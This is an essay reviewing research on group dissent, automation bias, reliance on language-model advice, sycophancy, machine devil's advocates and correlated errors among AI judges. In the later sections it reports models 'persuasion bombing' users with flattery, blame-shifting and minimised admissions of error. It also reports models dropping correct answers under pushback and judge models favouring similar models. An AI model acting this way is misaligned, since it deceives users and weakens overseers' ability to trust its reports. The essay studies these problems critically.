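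Criticism can also talk people out of a good decision. Nicholson and colleagues asked 56 groups of students to choose a university president, then to imagine that their choice had gone badly wrong over the next year and explain why. Of the 25 groups that had chosen wrongly, 44 per cent switched to the best candidate. Of the 31 that had chosen correctly, 58 per cent switched away from that candidate. The number of correct groups fell from 31 to 24. Nicholson and colleagues still conclude, from this and a second experiment with a control group, that the exercise improves decisions. But the first result is a reason for caution about any technique that has people criticise whatever option is being considered. People told to find fault will find some, and the group then needs a way to tell whether the fault is serious.

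### What disagreement costs

The benefits of dissent are harder to see outside the laboratory. Researchers distinguish task conflict, which is disagreement about the work, from relationship conflict, which is personal friction. A 2003 meta-analysis by De Dreu and Weingart linked both to worse team performance. A 2012 meta-analysis by De Wit, Greer and Jehn covered 116 studies of 8,880 groups. It also linked relationship conflict to poor results, but found almost no overall relationship between task conflict and performance.

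The average hides some differences that favour dissent. Task conflict looked more helpful in top management teams than in other teams, in studies that measured decision quality or financial results instead of general performance, and where it didn't come with personal friction. In *Distinguishing the effects of functional and dysfunctional conflict on strategic decision making* (1996), Amason had similarly found that in top management teams, arguing about the issues went with better decisions and personal conflict with worse ones.

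Most of this evidence comes from surveys, which can't easily separate cause from effect. A team whose project is failing will have more to argue about, so conflict can accompany poor performance without causing it. The experiments separate the two better because the researchers control who disagrees. Their weakness is that participants leave after an hour or two, so members of the pilot-selection groups didn't have to keep working with the person who had held up the meeting.

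The time that disagreement takes is easier to estimate. In the pilot experiment, groups that disagreed talked for about 10.6 minutes longer, or 32 minutes in total across three members. When nobody was right at the start, disagreement raised the success rate by 19 percentage points, so each additional correct decision took just under three hours of people's time. That is worth spending to hire an airline pilot but not to choose an office printer. The estimate leaves out lost goodwill, which may matter more than the time, especially if the same person has to object every week.

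### The State Department's dissent on Iraq

Dissent isn't worth these drawbacks if it has no effect on the decision-maker. On October 1, 2002, US intelligence agencies completed a joint assessment of Iraq's weapons for senior officials, called a National Intelligence Estimate. Most of the agencies judged that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons programme and would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade if nothing stopped it. The State Department's intelligence bureau (INR) disagreed.

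INR accepted that Saddam Hussein wanted nuclear weapons and that Iraq was making at least a limited effort to acquire related capabilities. But it didn't think the evidence made "a compelling case" that Iraq was pursuing a comprehensive programme, and it would not predict when Iraq would complete work that it did not see happening. The majority relied heavily on aluminium tubes that Iraq had tried to buy. INR agreed with Department of Energy experts that the tubes were poorly suited to enriching uranium, and thought they were more likely meant for artillery rockets. It also called claims that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa "highly dubious."

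Readers of the classified estimate could easily find the main objection. The first paragraph of the key judgments mentioned INR's alternative view, which appeared in full at the end of that section. But the remark about African uranium was in a box in an annex, some 60 pages after the main discussion of the subject.

The public version, which came out a few days later, acknowledged that some specialists thought the tubes were for conventional weapons, but it left out INR's name and its broader doubts about the nuclear programme. Congress voted to authorise force the following week. In January 2003 President George W. Bush cited the tubes and the African uranium in the State of the Union address. In July White House officials said that neither Bush nor the national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, had read the whole estimate. After the invasion, US inspectors concluded that Iraq had ended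 its nuclear programme in 1991 and found no concerted effort to restart it.

Giving INR's dissent a more prominent place than the annex might have changed nothing, because Bush had asked Congress for authority to use force in September, before the estimate existed. INR was also not reliable on everything. It agreed with the mistaken judgement that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, so a reader who looked for dissent on those questions would have been falsely reassured. Still, INR had done what a dissenter is supposed to do by stating a view, giving reasons and getting them into the document, and the people making the case for war could carry on as though it hadn't.

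### When dissent is worth having

Dissent helps most when people know different things. In the pilot experiment, every group with complete information chose correctly, so an argument would only have delayed them. The Psychologist, describing another meta-analysis of information sharing, reports that teams fail to share information when they most need to, and that a highly structured discussion helps. A manager could start by asking each analyst what they know that the others probably don't, rather than whether they agree, since everyone agrees in a hidden profile.

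It also helps if the dissenter really believes the objection, although the evidence comes mainly from what people think and write after hearing an argument, and none of the newer experiments described here repeats Nemeth's comparison. A manager can't order someone to believe that a plan is bad, but can choose people who already disagree, as Schulz-Hardt and colleagues recommend for committees, or make disagreement normal. In an experiment that Nicholson and colleagues describe, groups that had learned to value independent, critical thought solved more hidden profiles than groups that had learned to value consensus. If nobody sincerely objects, appointing a devil's advocate is a reasonable alternative to leaving a recommendation unchallenged, as long as someone then judges whether the objections are any good.

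The dissenter also needs access to whoever decides. De Dreu and West found in *Minority dissent and team innovation* (2001) that teams with more minority dissent introduced more innovations, but only if members took a large part in decisions. Employees who expect nobody to listen may stop objecting, and their silence then looks like agreement. INR had its views printed, but this gave it weaker access than a conversation in which the president could have asked why the Energy Department's experts doubted the claim about the tubes.

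Finally, the decision must still be open, and people start to close it earlier than they realise. Of 17 discussions that Nicholson and colleagues studied closely, 14 began with someone asking each member to name a favourite. In an earlier experiment by Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt, 40 per cent of groups that exchanged facts before preferences solved the hidden profile, against 7 per cent of groups that exchanged preferences first. Briefings for managers commonly put the recommendation first. That saves time for a reader who will accept it anyway, but a manager who wants to hear objections should ask what the facts are, and who holds them, before anyone makes a recommendation.

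## Do people question what a machine tells them?

Asking for the facts helps only if the manager is prepared to doubt the answer. Psychologists studying aircraft cockpits in the 1990s found that people often don't doubt a machine, and named the problem automation bias. It leads to two kinds of mistake. In an error of commission, someone follows the machine's wrong advice without checking it, or despite evidence against it. For example, a manager might buy a company because the briefing understated its debts. In an error of omission, someone misses a problem, such as a lawsuit, because the machine didn't point it out.

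The best-known explanation comes from a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which drew on studies from aviation, medicine and the military. As *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises it, they traced both mistakes to how people divide their attention. Someone using an automated aid usually has other work to do. If the aid is nearly always right, checking it rarely finds an error, so they attend more to the other work. When the aid is wrong, they haven't looked at the evidence, or have looked without taking it in. This happens most when people are busy.

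Skipping the check can be sensible. Suppose one briefing in fifty contains a serious error and a proper check takes half an hour. A manager would spend 25 hours on checks for every error found, and 49 of every 50 checks would seem wasted.

### Experiments in a simulated cockpit

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes experiments that tested whether an automated aid makes people less watchful. In the first, 80 students completed eight simulated flights on a computer. They used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching gauges and a map, and had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half of them had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. These students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

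Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions on another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, even though the gauges or map showed that they were wrong. On average, these students underestimated the aid, thinking its instructions were right about 82 per cent of the time when the true figure was 94 per cent.

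The aid still improved their overall scores. The table shows the average number of correct responses. The two middle rows are calculated from Skitka's averages.

| Events | With the aid | Without the aid | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 | +11.2 |
| 6 that the aid didn't announce | 3.6 | 5.8 | −2.3 |
| 6 on which the aid's instruction was wrong | 2.1 | 6.0 | −3.9 |
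| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 | +5.0 |

The aid prevented about 11 mistakes and caused about six. It would have done more harm than good if each mistake it caused had been more than about 1.8 times as serious as each one it prevented. It would also have stopped helping if it had been wrong on about 20 per cent of events instead of 12, assuming the students had trusted it just as much.

A second experiment tested whether having a partner would help, by comparing 48 students working alone with 48 pairs, each made up of a pilot and a co-pilot. The pairs did no better. Across the experiment, participants missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Displaying the word "Verify" next to each instruction made no difference, and telling students that they must verify every instruction didn't help significantly. Students taught about automation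 bias beforehand followed fewer wrong instructions (2.59, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training), but the teaching had no effect on how many events they missed. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick report the same pattern in the published version.

This difference makes sense, because a wrong instruction gives a well-trained person something to check, while a missing announcement doesn't. The co-pilots also had 75 multiplication problems to solve, so the experiment doesn't show that a colleague with nothing else to do would be useless. But many people who review machine-written briefings are just as busy.

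Experiments on whether accountability makes people check a machine more carefully have had mixed results. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that making professional pilots accountable had no significant effect in a flight simulator. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more often and made fewer errors, but the researchers found this only afterwards, and it may just mean that conscientious pilots both feel responsible and check their instruments. In an experiment with students published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that holding people accountable for their accuracy or overall performance reduced both kinds of error.

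Mosier and colleagues also found that pilots tended to "remember" seeing expected cues that hadn't been there. An organisation therefore shouldn't rely on asking reviewers afterwards whether they checked the sources.

### The same mistakes with language models

Unlike a cockpit alarm, a language model can give a page of reasons for its answer. Those reasons should help people catch mistakes, but they can also make a wrong answer more convincing. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) reviews this research before testing language models themselves. It reports that explanations can increase over-reliance on AI, but can reduce it when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone. A briefing condensed from dozens of documents is rarely easy to check.

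Much of the recent evidence comes from doctors, whose cases have known answers. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. About 70 per cent did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

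Doctors who received the correct recommendations scored 84.9 per cent on average, and those who received the flawed ones scored 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. Because only half the cases contained errors, the loss on those cases was probably nearer 28 points. Twenty hours of training didn't protect the doctors from the errors. The trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether the flawed advice was worse than no advice.

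Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied when doctors change their minds. They asked 46 dermatology doctors to answer 16 questions each, then showed them a model's answer with its sources. The doctors rated whether each source supported the model's answer and could then revise their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong.

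The sources had a large influence on both kinds of change. Doctors who were right when the model was wrong kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases if no source seemed to support the model, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. The doctors had looked at the sources, as a careful reader should, and many still ended up with the wrong answer. But these numbers are small, and the researchers didn't randomly assign which answers would appear well supported. Some questions may have had a plausible wrong answer that persuaded the doctors and affected how they judged the sources.

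The measured rate of automation bias depends on which decisions researchers count. In the dermatology study, doctors changed a right answer to a wrong one in 3 per cent of all decisions, but in most of those decisions they had no chance to make that mistake. In the 48 cases where the doctor started out right and the model was wrong, doctors gave up the right answer 35 per cent of the time.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports automation bias in 7 per cent of assessments (38 harmful changes in 560) when medical experts used an AI tool to estimate how much of a tissue sample consisted of tumour cells. The experts switched to the tool's side of an important threshold only 67 times, so more than half of their switches made the assessment worse. Time pressure didn't make harmful switches more common, but it seemed to make the resulting estimates less accurate. A manager who reads that automation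 bias affects 7 per cent of decisions should ask how often the machine was wrong.

The bias also appears outside medicine. *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments in which people solved reasoning problems and could consult an AI assistant whose answers the researchers secretly controlled. Accuracy rose by about 25 percentage points when the assistant was right and fell by about 15 when it was wrong, and people became more confident in both cases. Across 1,372 participants, people accepted wrong answers 73.2 per cent of the time and overruled them 19.7 per cent of the time, according to Orland's *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking*. Wrong answers still lowered accuracy when people had money at stake or were short of time. Shaw and Nave report that people who trusted AI more and enjoyed thinking less were more likely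 to follow its answers.

On those figures, an assistant would raise the average score if it was right more than about 38 per cent of the time. Following it was therefore a good policy for most participants, but they had difficulty recognising when they should have stopped.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on AI risks, describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work, or when they had a favourable view of AI. The review also cites a study in which clinicians were 6 per cent worse at detecting tumours unaided three months after AI support was introduced. If the same happens to analysts, an organisation could keep its reviewers but lose some of their ability to spot bad briefings. However, the review describes this research as early,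 and the decline may not continue beyond three months.

### Good advice that people ignore

People also reject correct advice from machines. In 171 cases in the dermatology study, the doctor began with a wrong answer and the model had the right one. The doctors kept their wrong answer in 61 of them. They switched from a right answer to the model's wrong one only 17 times, so ignoring good advice led to more wrong answers than following bad advice. Doctors accepted correct advice 76.9 per cent of the time when a source seemed to support it, but only 34 per cent when none did.

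This reluctance is older than language models. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named it "algorithm aversion" in 2015. In their experiments, people who had watched a statistical model make forecasts were less willing to bet on it than people who hadn't, even if they had seen it beat a human forecaster. They forgave a person's mistakes more readily than the model's. In 2019 Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found that ordinary people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. National security professionals gave algorithmic advice less weight than ordinary people did, which made their forecasts less accurate.

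Ignoring advice may also explain why access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnoses in a trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. The researchers randomly gave some of 50 doctors access to the model. GPT-4 on its own scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors who used conventional resources. Some doctors may have dismissed good answers, but others may have asked poorer questions than the researchers, who wrote the instructions when they tested the model alone. A more recent trial, summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), found that doctors did improve with AI, though the two together were still not clearly better than the AI alone.

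People tend to rely too much on a machine when it has usually been right, its mistakes look like its correct answers, and checking takes time they need for something else. They tend to rely too little when they have seen it fail, when they consider themselves experts, or when it has raised too many false alarms. The same manager could easily go from one error to the other. After months of accepting every briefing, a manager who discovers an invented quotation may stop reading them altogether, even though the briefings have not got worse.

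Machine-written briefings seem more likely to encourage too much trust, at least at first. A manager can check a weather forecast the next day but may never learn that a briefing left out an analyst's warning.

### Nvidia's share price

In *Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025) showed about 300 managers and executives a recent chart of the share price of Nvidia, which makes the chips used to run AI. Each participant privately predicted what the price would be a month later. The researchers then randomly assigned them either to discuss the question in small groups or to consult ChatGPT without talking to anyone. Afterwards, everyone made a second prediction.

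Çelebi (2025) reports in *AI made executives worse at stock picking* that managers who consulted ChatGPT raised their forecasts by an average of $5.11, while those who talked to their peers lowered theirs by an average of $2.20. The ChatGPT group also became more likely to give forecasts with decimals, which the researchers treated as a sign of overconfidence, and the discussion group became less likely to. At the end of the month, the ChatGPT group's second forecasts were less accurate than its first, and the discussion group's were more accurate.

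The accuracy result is much weaker than a sample of 300 suggests, because everyone predicted the same share price on the same date and the forecasts could be compared with only one outcome. The two groups started with similar expectations. After the consultation, the midpoint between their averages was about $1.46 above where they had started. If Nvidia's price had ended the month above that midpoint, the ChatGPT group's average would have been closer. Testing another thirty stocks in different months would help a great deal with this problem, which even three thousand more managers wouldn't solve.

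The findings on optimism and confidence are more reliable, because they don't depend on what happened to Nvidia. Random assignment makes it likely that the consultation caused the changes, but decimals are an imperfect measure of confidence. Someone who has just read an answer full of precise figures might write $124.50 instead of $125 without being any surer of it. One group also talked to people while the other worked alone, so the source of advice wasn't the only difference between them. A third group that simply thought again, or one that discussed ChatGPT's answer together, would have helped separate these effects.

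No direct replication seems to have appeared, but research on the models' own forecasts offers a reason to expect the optimism to recur. Markus' Academy's *ChatGPT's Stock Return Biases* (2026), a summary of work presented by the finance professor T. Clifton Green, reports that language models ranking stocks relied strongly on past returns and were too optimistic. Changing the instructions reduced that reliance only modestly. Nvidia's price had risen sharply, so a model that expected the trend to continue would push managers' forecasts upwards. The effect might be smaller, or even reversed, for a company whose shares had been falling.

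The managers' version of ChatGPT also had no live market data. *Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk, 2026) tested four more recent systems and found repeated reasoning mistakes and some outdated or invented information. It also found that the models could beat the market when people guided and supervised them. It is therefore unclear whether managers with a better tool would still make worse forecasts than managers who talked to each other.

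Parra-Moyano and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT's detailed, confident answers impressed managers, while peers made managers wary of looking naive. The study's design can't test this explanation, but it fits the earlier evidence on dissent. A colleague can say that the price looks absurd and wait for a reply, whereas ChatGPT was less likely to include that objection in an answer to someone who had only asked where the price was going.

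### Can a model replace a colleague?

A much larger experiment had more favourable results. In 2025 Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues published "The Cybernetic Teammate," a field experiment with 776 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble. The professionals developed ideas for new products, alone or in pairs, with or without AI, and expert judges rated their proposals.

People working alone with AI did about as well as pairs without it. Compared with people working alone without AI, they scored higher by 0.37 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores vary), and pairs without AI scored higher by 0.24. Pairs with AI scored about the same on average as individuals with AI, but were more likely to produce one of the very best proposals. People using AI also reported more positive emotions about the work.

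This doesn't contradict the Nvidia experiment, because the tasks required different things from a colleague. Someone developing a product can use a good suggestion and discard the rest, so another source of ideas is nearly always welcome, whereas someone making a forecast needs to know when a persuasive argument is wrong. The Procter & Gamble researchers didn't plant a wrong answer for participants to catch, and their judges rated the proposals, not how the products later sold. Their experiment is good evidence that a model can replace some of a colleague's contribution to a first draft, but much weaker evidence on whether it can replace a colleague who objects to the draft.

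An experiment from 2023 had already found that the task makes a large difference. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026), published in *Organization Science*, describes the experiment, which involved 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), some of whom used GPT-4. On a creative task, consultants with GPT-4 performed 40 per cent better than those without it, according to the BCG Henderson Institute, the firm's research arm. On a business problem chosen because it lay outside GPT-4's abilities, consultants using the model were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those without it. The institute reports this gap as 23 per cent, measured relative to the success rate without AI. Even consultants who had been warned that GPT-4 might be wrong did not challenge its answer.

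GPT-4 is now several generations old, and a current model might well solve that business problem, so the 19 points are a poor estimate of the harm a model would do today. Experiments in which researchers plant the errors stay relevant for longer, because they measure what people do with a wrong answer, whichever model wrote it. Newer models mainly change how often people receive wrong answers.

Fewer errors could make people less careful, as Parasuraman and Manzey's account implies, but the total harm may still fall. If a model is wrong 12 per cent of the time and its users accept 35 per cent of its errors, about 4.2 wrong answers in every 100 get through. If a better model is wrong only 2 per cent of the time, and its users relax and accept 70 per cent of its errors, that number falls to 1.4. The organisation is better off on average, but its reviewers catch only 30 per cent of the model's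 errors. This matters most when a single mistake could do serious damage.

### What happens when people push back

Some people do challenge a model, usually by typing their objection into the same chat. Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* describes a study of 72 BCG consultants who did this with GPT-4 while analysing a fictitious company's clothing brands to recommend one for investment. The researchers examined 4,339 prompts and classified the forms of persuasion in GPT-4's replies.

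When a consultant first questioned the recommendation, GPT-4 typically produced more statistics and information to support it. When questioned further, it apologised, flattered the consultant and gave assurances about how carefully it had worked, but kept the same conclusion. If the consultant persisted, it combined more kinds of argument, including claims to credibility and attempts to build rapport. In some replies it admitted a mistake but called it minor. In one, it apologised for the "confusion" and then suggested that the consultant had failed to provide any financial data.

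The researchers call this "persuasion bombing." *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) gives the number of consultants as 244, which may be the larger group from which the 72 came. Downes, a writer on education and technology, objects that the model dates from 2023 and that the task may not have had a correct answer. The second objection is important because an analyst who is right should also respond to a challenge with more evidence, so a firm defence is a fault only if the original answer was wrong. A record of GPT-4's replies also can't show how many consultants would have reached a better conclusion if the model had conceded.

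The study still casts doubt on the common safeguard of putting a person in charge and assuming their questions will expose any mistakes. The consultants were sceptical enough to ask questions, but the system they were trying to check supplied the answers.

Other models may do the reverse and abandon a correct answer as soon as the user objects, a form of sycophancy. A manager therefore learns little from whether a model keeps or changes its answer when challenged. Checking the company's accounts, or calling someone who has read them, gives the manager evidence independent of the model's response.

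## Can a machine supply the disagreement?

If questioning the model that wrote a briefing tells a manager little, the manager could ask another model to criticize the briefing. This would cost almost nothing and take minutes. A model has no promotion to lose and no working relationship to protect, which removes two common reasons for keeping quiet. It can also argue any side on request, so a manager could read the case against an acquisition and the case for a bigger one on the same day. People may be less offended by criticism from software, but they may also take it less seriously.

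### Machine devil's advocates in human groups

In 2024 Chun-Wei Chiang and colleagues presented a language-model devil's advocate for groups that already had an AI adviser. Some later experiments asked whether a machine that disagrees helps a lone human dissenter. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) reports that a junior member of a group felt less isolated with a machine devil's advocate present. But the devil's advocate had only a subtle effect on decisions, and another junior member thought it would be better to save the energy if the outcome would be the same.

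Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, with 96 Korean participants in 24 groups. Each group had three "seniors" and one "junior", and the seniors could award the junior a bonus. The researchers' instructions led seniors to prefer a safe option and juniors a bold one. Every group made one decision without AI and one with it. In one version, GPT-4o posted a counterargument every eight turns, usually as a question. In the other, the junior could also send GPT-4o private messages, which it reworded and posted as its own.

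Juniors rated the decision process at 4.92 out of 7 on average with the counterarguments alone, 3.79 without AI, and 2.92 with the private channel. With the private channel, they also felt less safe disagreeing than they did without AI (3.17 compared with 4.25). They had expected their views to carry more weight coming from the machine, but saw the seniors dismiss them. One senior told the researchers, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it."

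Final decisions matched the seniors' preference about 80 per cent of the time. The tasks had no right answer, so nobody can say whether the seniors should have changed their minds. Three people who agree will also usually outvote one. The ratings come from only about a dozen juniors for each version. Still, a manager who installs a machine so that junior staff can object safely should check that it isn't making them feel worse. Even if juniors are happier with the process, they may have no more influence than before.

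Chiang later worked on an experiment that did have a right answer. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) gave 138 groups of three strangers a hidden-profile task: choosing the best of three candidates for a university post. For each candidate, every member saw four ratings that the whole group had and two that only they had. In two thirds of the groups, GPT-5 followed the chat. After each message, it scored how useful three responses would be: a summary, a nudge to a quiet member, or a devil's advocate's case for another option. It posted the highest-scoring response if the score was above 70 out of 100. Some groups saw these messages together, while in others each member got them privately.

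Without GPT-5, all three members chose the right candidate in 15 of the 46 groups (33 per cent). With it, they did so in 26 of 46 (57 per cent), whether the messages were public or private. GPT-5 had not seen the candidates' ratings, so it can't simply have told the members the answer.

This is the best result so far for a machine that joins the discussion, but it is weak evidence about devil's advocacy, because the researchers tested the three responses only together. The groups with GPT-5 also posted about 60 per cent more messages agreeing on a choice, which would be an unexpected effect of devil's advocacy. A group counted as successful only if it was unanimous, so some of the gain may have come from persuading a last holdout who was wrong. Each member's information also favoured a different candidate, so the groups were set up to disagree from the start. The experiment didn't test the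 situation in which a devil's advocate should be most useful, when everyone begins by agreeing on the wrong option.

In a larger experiment, reported in *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, 2025), 1,475 people in 281 groups had to choose a city for a sporting event. Groups had a GPT-4o facilitator, a human facilitator, a single message asking them to share information, or no help. GPT-4o got groups to share more information, mainly by drawing in the least active members, but neither it nor the human facilitator significantly affected the final choice. The two experiments used different models, tasks and group sizes, so it is hard to say why only one found better decisions. Neither shows that a machine's objections alone improve decisions.

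### Why models tend to agree

A model playing devil's advocate objects because someone told it to, and without that instruction models lean towards agreement. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy, is usually traced by researchers to training on people's approval. Developers show people two answers to the same question, ask which is better, and adjust the model to make answers like the preferred one more likely. If people choose the answer that agrees with them even slightly more often, many thousands of these comparisons will teach the model to agree. Earlier research found that people often do prefer a well-written sycophantic answer.

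In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) dispute how much of the problem this explains. They tested three small models whose developers publish a copy after each stage of training. After training on example answers, the stage before training on comparisons, the models already showed at least 92 per cent of the sycophancy they had after the comparisons. Training on comparisons increased sycophancy in only four of nine tests, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

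So the developers' choice of examples may matter more than users' approval. The two are hard to separate completely, because example answers often come from older models that developers had already trained on approval. The three models are also much smaller than those that write briefings for most companies. Their finished versions sided with the user's stated opinion 92 to 94 per cent of the time when choosing between two options. Under repeated pushback on questions of fact, they abandoned correct answers 43 to 68 per cent of the time.

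Sycophancy is hard to measure because agreement is a fault only when the user is wrong. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) therefore classifies each of the user's claims as valid or not before grading the model's reply. It also cites research on personal advice in which AI systems approved of users' actions more often than people did, even when the actions were unsafe or unethical.

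Much larger models also adapt to what the user seems to want. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* reports a test of Claude Opus 4.7, GPT 5.5 and two other models. Each prompt described a correlation between the use of generative AI and some result for an organisation, with too little evidence to show that one caused the other. When asked for academic scrutiny, the models pointed out this lack of evidence in 92 to 100 per cent of answers. When asked for practical advice, they did so in only 7 to 18 per cent. A one-line request to reconsider the causal relationships raised the rate to between 71 and 100 per cent.

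The models could therefore produce the objection, but a manager who asked what to do would rarely have seen it. None of the scenarios had good causal evidence, so a model that questioned the causal evidence every time would have scored perfectly. The request to reconsider also hinted at the answer the user wanted, and the models may have been following that hint.

### When an objection is informative

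A model that objects on command has a similar weakness. Suppose 20 of every 100 plans have a serious flaw. An analyst objects to 12 of the flawed plans and 8 of the sound ones, so a plan the analyst objects to has a 60 per cent chance of being flawed, compared with 20 per cent for all plans. A model told to attack every plan objects to all 100, so the chance stays at 20 per cent. The manager can still check the model's reasons, but learns nothing from the fact that it objected.

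Asking a model to be sceptical may work better than asking it to oppose. Mao and colleagues simulated company boards with GPT-4o and gave them proposals, some of which contained a fatal flaw such as inconsistent arithmetic or a breach of regulations. Boards whose members were told to trust AI approved 86.5 per cent of the flawed proposals, compared with 14.9 per cent for boards whose members were told to value verification and human oversight. Both groups approved the same share of the sound proposals, 97.5 per cent. However, the flaws were all visible in the text, and real plans often fail for reasons nobody wrote down. Many of the proposals were also about handing decisions to AI, so the sceptical instructions may have turned the boards against them directly.

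A sceptical model can still accept reassurance too easily. *Trusting the Tool* gave models code to check for security holes, along with notes from an analysis program, some of them false. When a note falsely described a safety check as present, the models' detection of real holes fell by up to 19 percentage points compared with true notes about the same operations. Notes that falsely described a check as missing never significantly reduced accuracy, because the models tended to look for the check and find it.

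*Trusting the Tool* also tested ways to make models less trusting. Instructions didn't reliably help, and the most promising one failed on new examples. Having the model check each note in a separate step, and then showing it which notes had failed, raised one model's accuracy by 12 points when the assurances were false. The gain for a second model was smaller and could have been chance. If models treat business documents the same way, a machine critic may accept a sentence such as "the lawyers have approved the contracts" without looking further. A manager would do better to have a model check that sentence separately than to tell it to be careful.

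### Five critics can count as one and a half

A manager who worries that one machine critic will miss something might ask five. The benefit depends on how often the five make the same mistakes. Let r be the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the critics always go wrong together.

If n critics are equally reliable and each has error variance s², their average has variance s²(1 + (n − 1)r) / n. The average of m independent critics would have variance s² / m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent opinions:

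m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Five critics with r = 0.6 count as about 1.5 independent critics, and five with r = 0.2 count as about 2.8. Adding critics can't raise the number above 1/r, so even a thousand with r = 0.6 would count as fewer than 1.7.

The formula describes an average, but a manager looking for flaws needs only one critic to find each flaw. Correlation still makes a second critic much less useful. Suppose each critic misses a certain kind of flaw 30 per cent of the time. Two independent critics would both miss it 9 per cent of the time (0.3²). If their misses are correlated at r = 0.6, they would both miss it 21.6 per cent of the time (0.3² + 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.7).

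Models share many errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third if they had picked wrong answers at random. This is a rate of agreement, so it can't be used as r in the formula. More accurate models agreed on more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models improve. Models that graded answers gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. A critic may therefore be more lenient with a briefing from a similar model, which would matter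 to an AI company whose own model reviews its risk report.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families. The models judged how two sentences were related, for example whether one followed from or contradicted the other, and Kohli counted the majority view of 100 people as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine models counted as about 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time, whereas they would have been wrong about 0.02 per cent of the time if their errors had been independent. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more similar.

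Kohli estimates that panels of people count as 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges on the same kinds of question. That comparison probably favors people, because the human panels were drawn at random from the same pool of answers that defined what was correct.

Newer models don't seem to have solved the problem. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked models to pick the better of two answers in 400 cases. They tested six recent models from large AI companies, called "leading" models here, and five that anyone can download, called "small" models.

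| Panel | Models | r | Effective number | Majority correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| All leading models | 6 | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| Small models | 5 | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Leading and small models | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

Among the single-type panels, the small models are the most independent relative to their number but also the least accurate. Three strong models that mostly agree were more accurate here than the mixed panel of eleven, so a manager shouldn't choose critics by independence alone. On 300 harder cases about safety, though, the mixed panel did slightly better, with 71 per cent correct compared with 68.

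Buying models from different companies isn't enough to get different errors. In the same research, leading models from different companies had about the same error correlation as three models from Google (0.42 and 0.40). Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a better way to predict which models fail together. They compressed the answers of 38 models with a program like those used to make zip files. If two models' answers compressed together take up little more space than one model's answers alone, they share many patterns. The pairs with the least in common had about half as much shared failure on other tests as the pairs with the most in common, after a correction for chance. The relationship is fairly weak, and an organisation with enough past cases could measure directly which critics fail together.

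### Who has to act on the objection?

A human dissenter may know something that isn't in the file, and can come back next week to ask what happened. A model has only the information it receives and normally stops once it has answered, so someone else has to decide that its objection matters.

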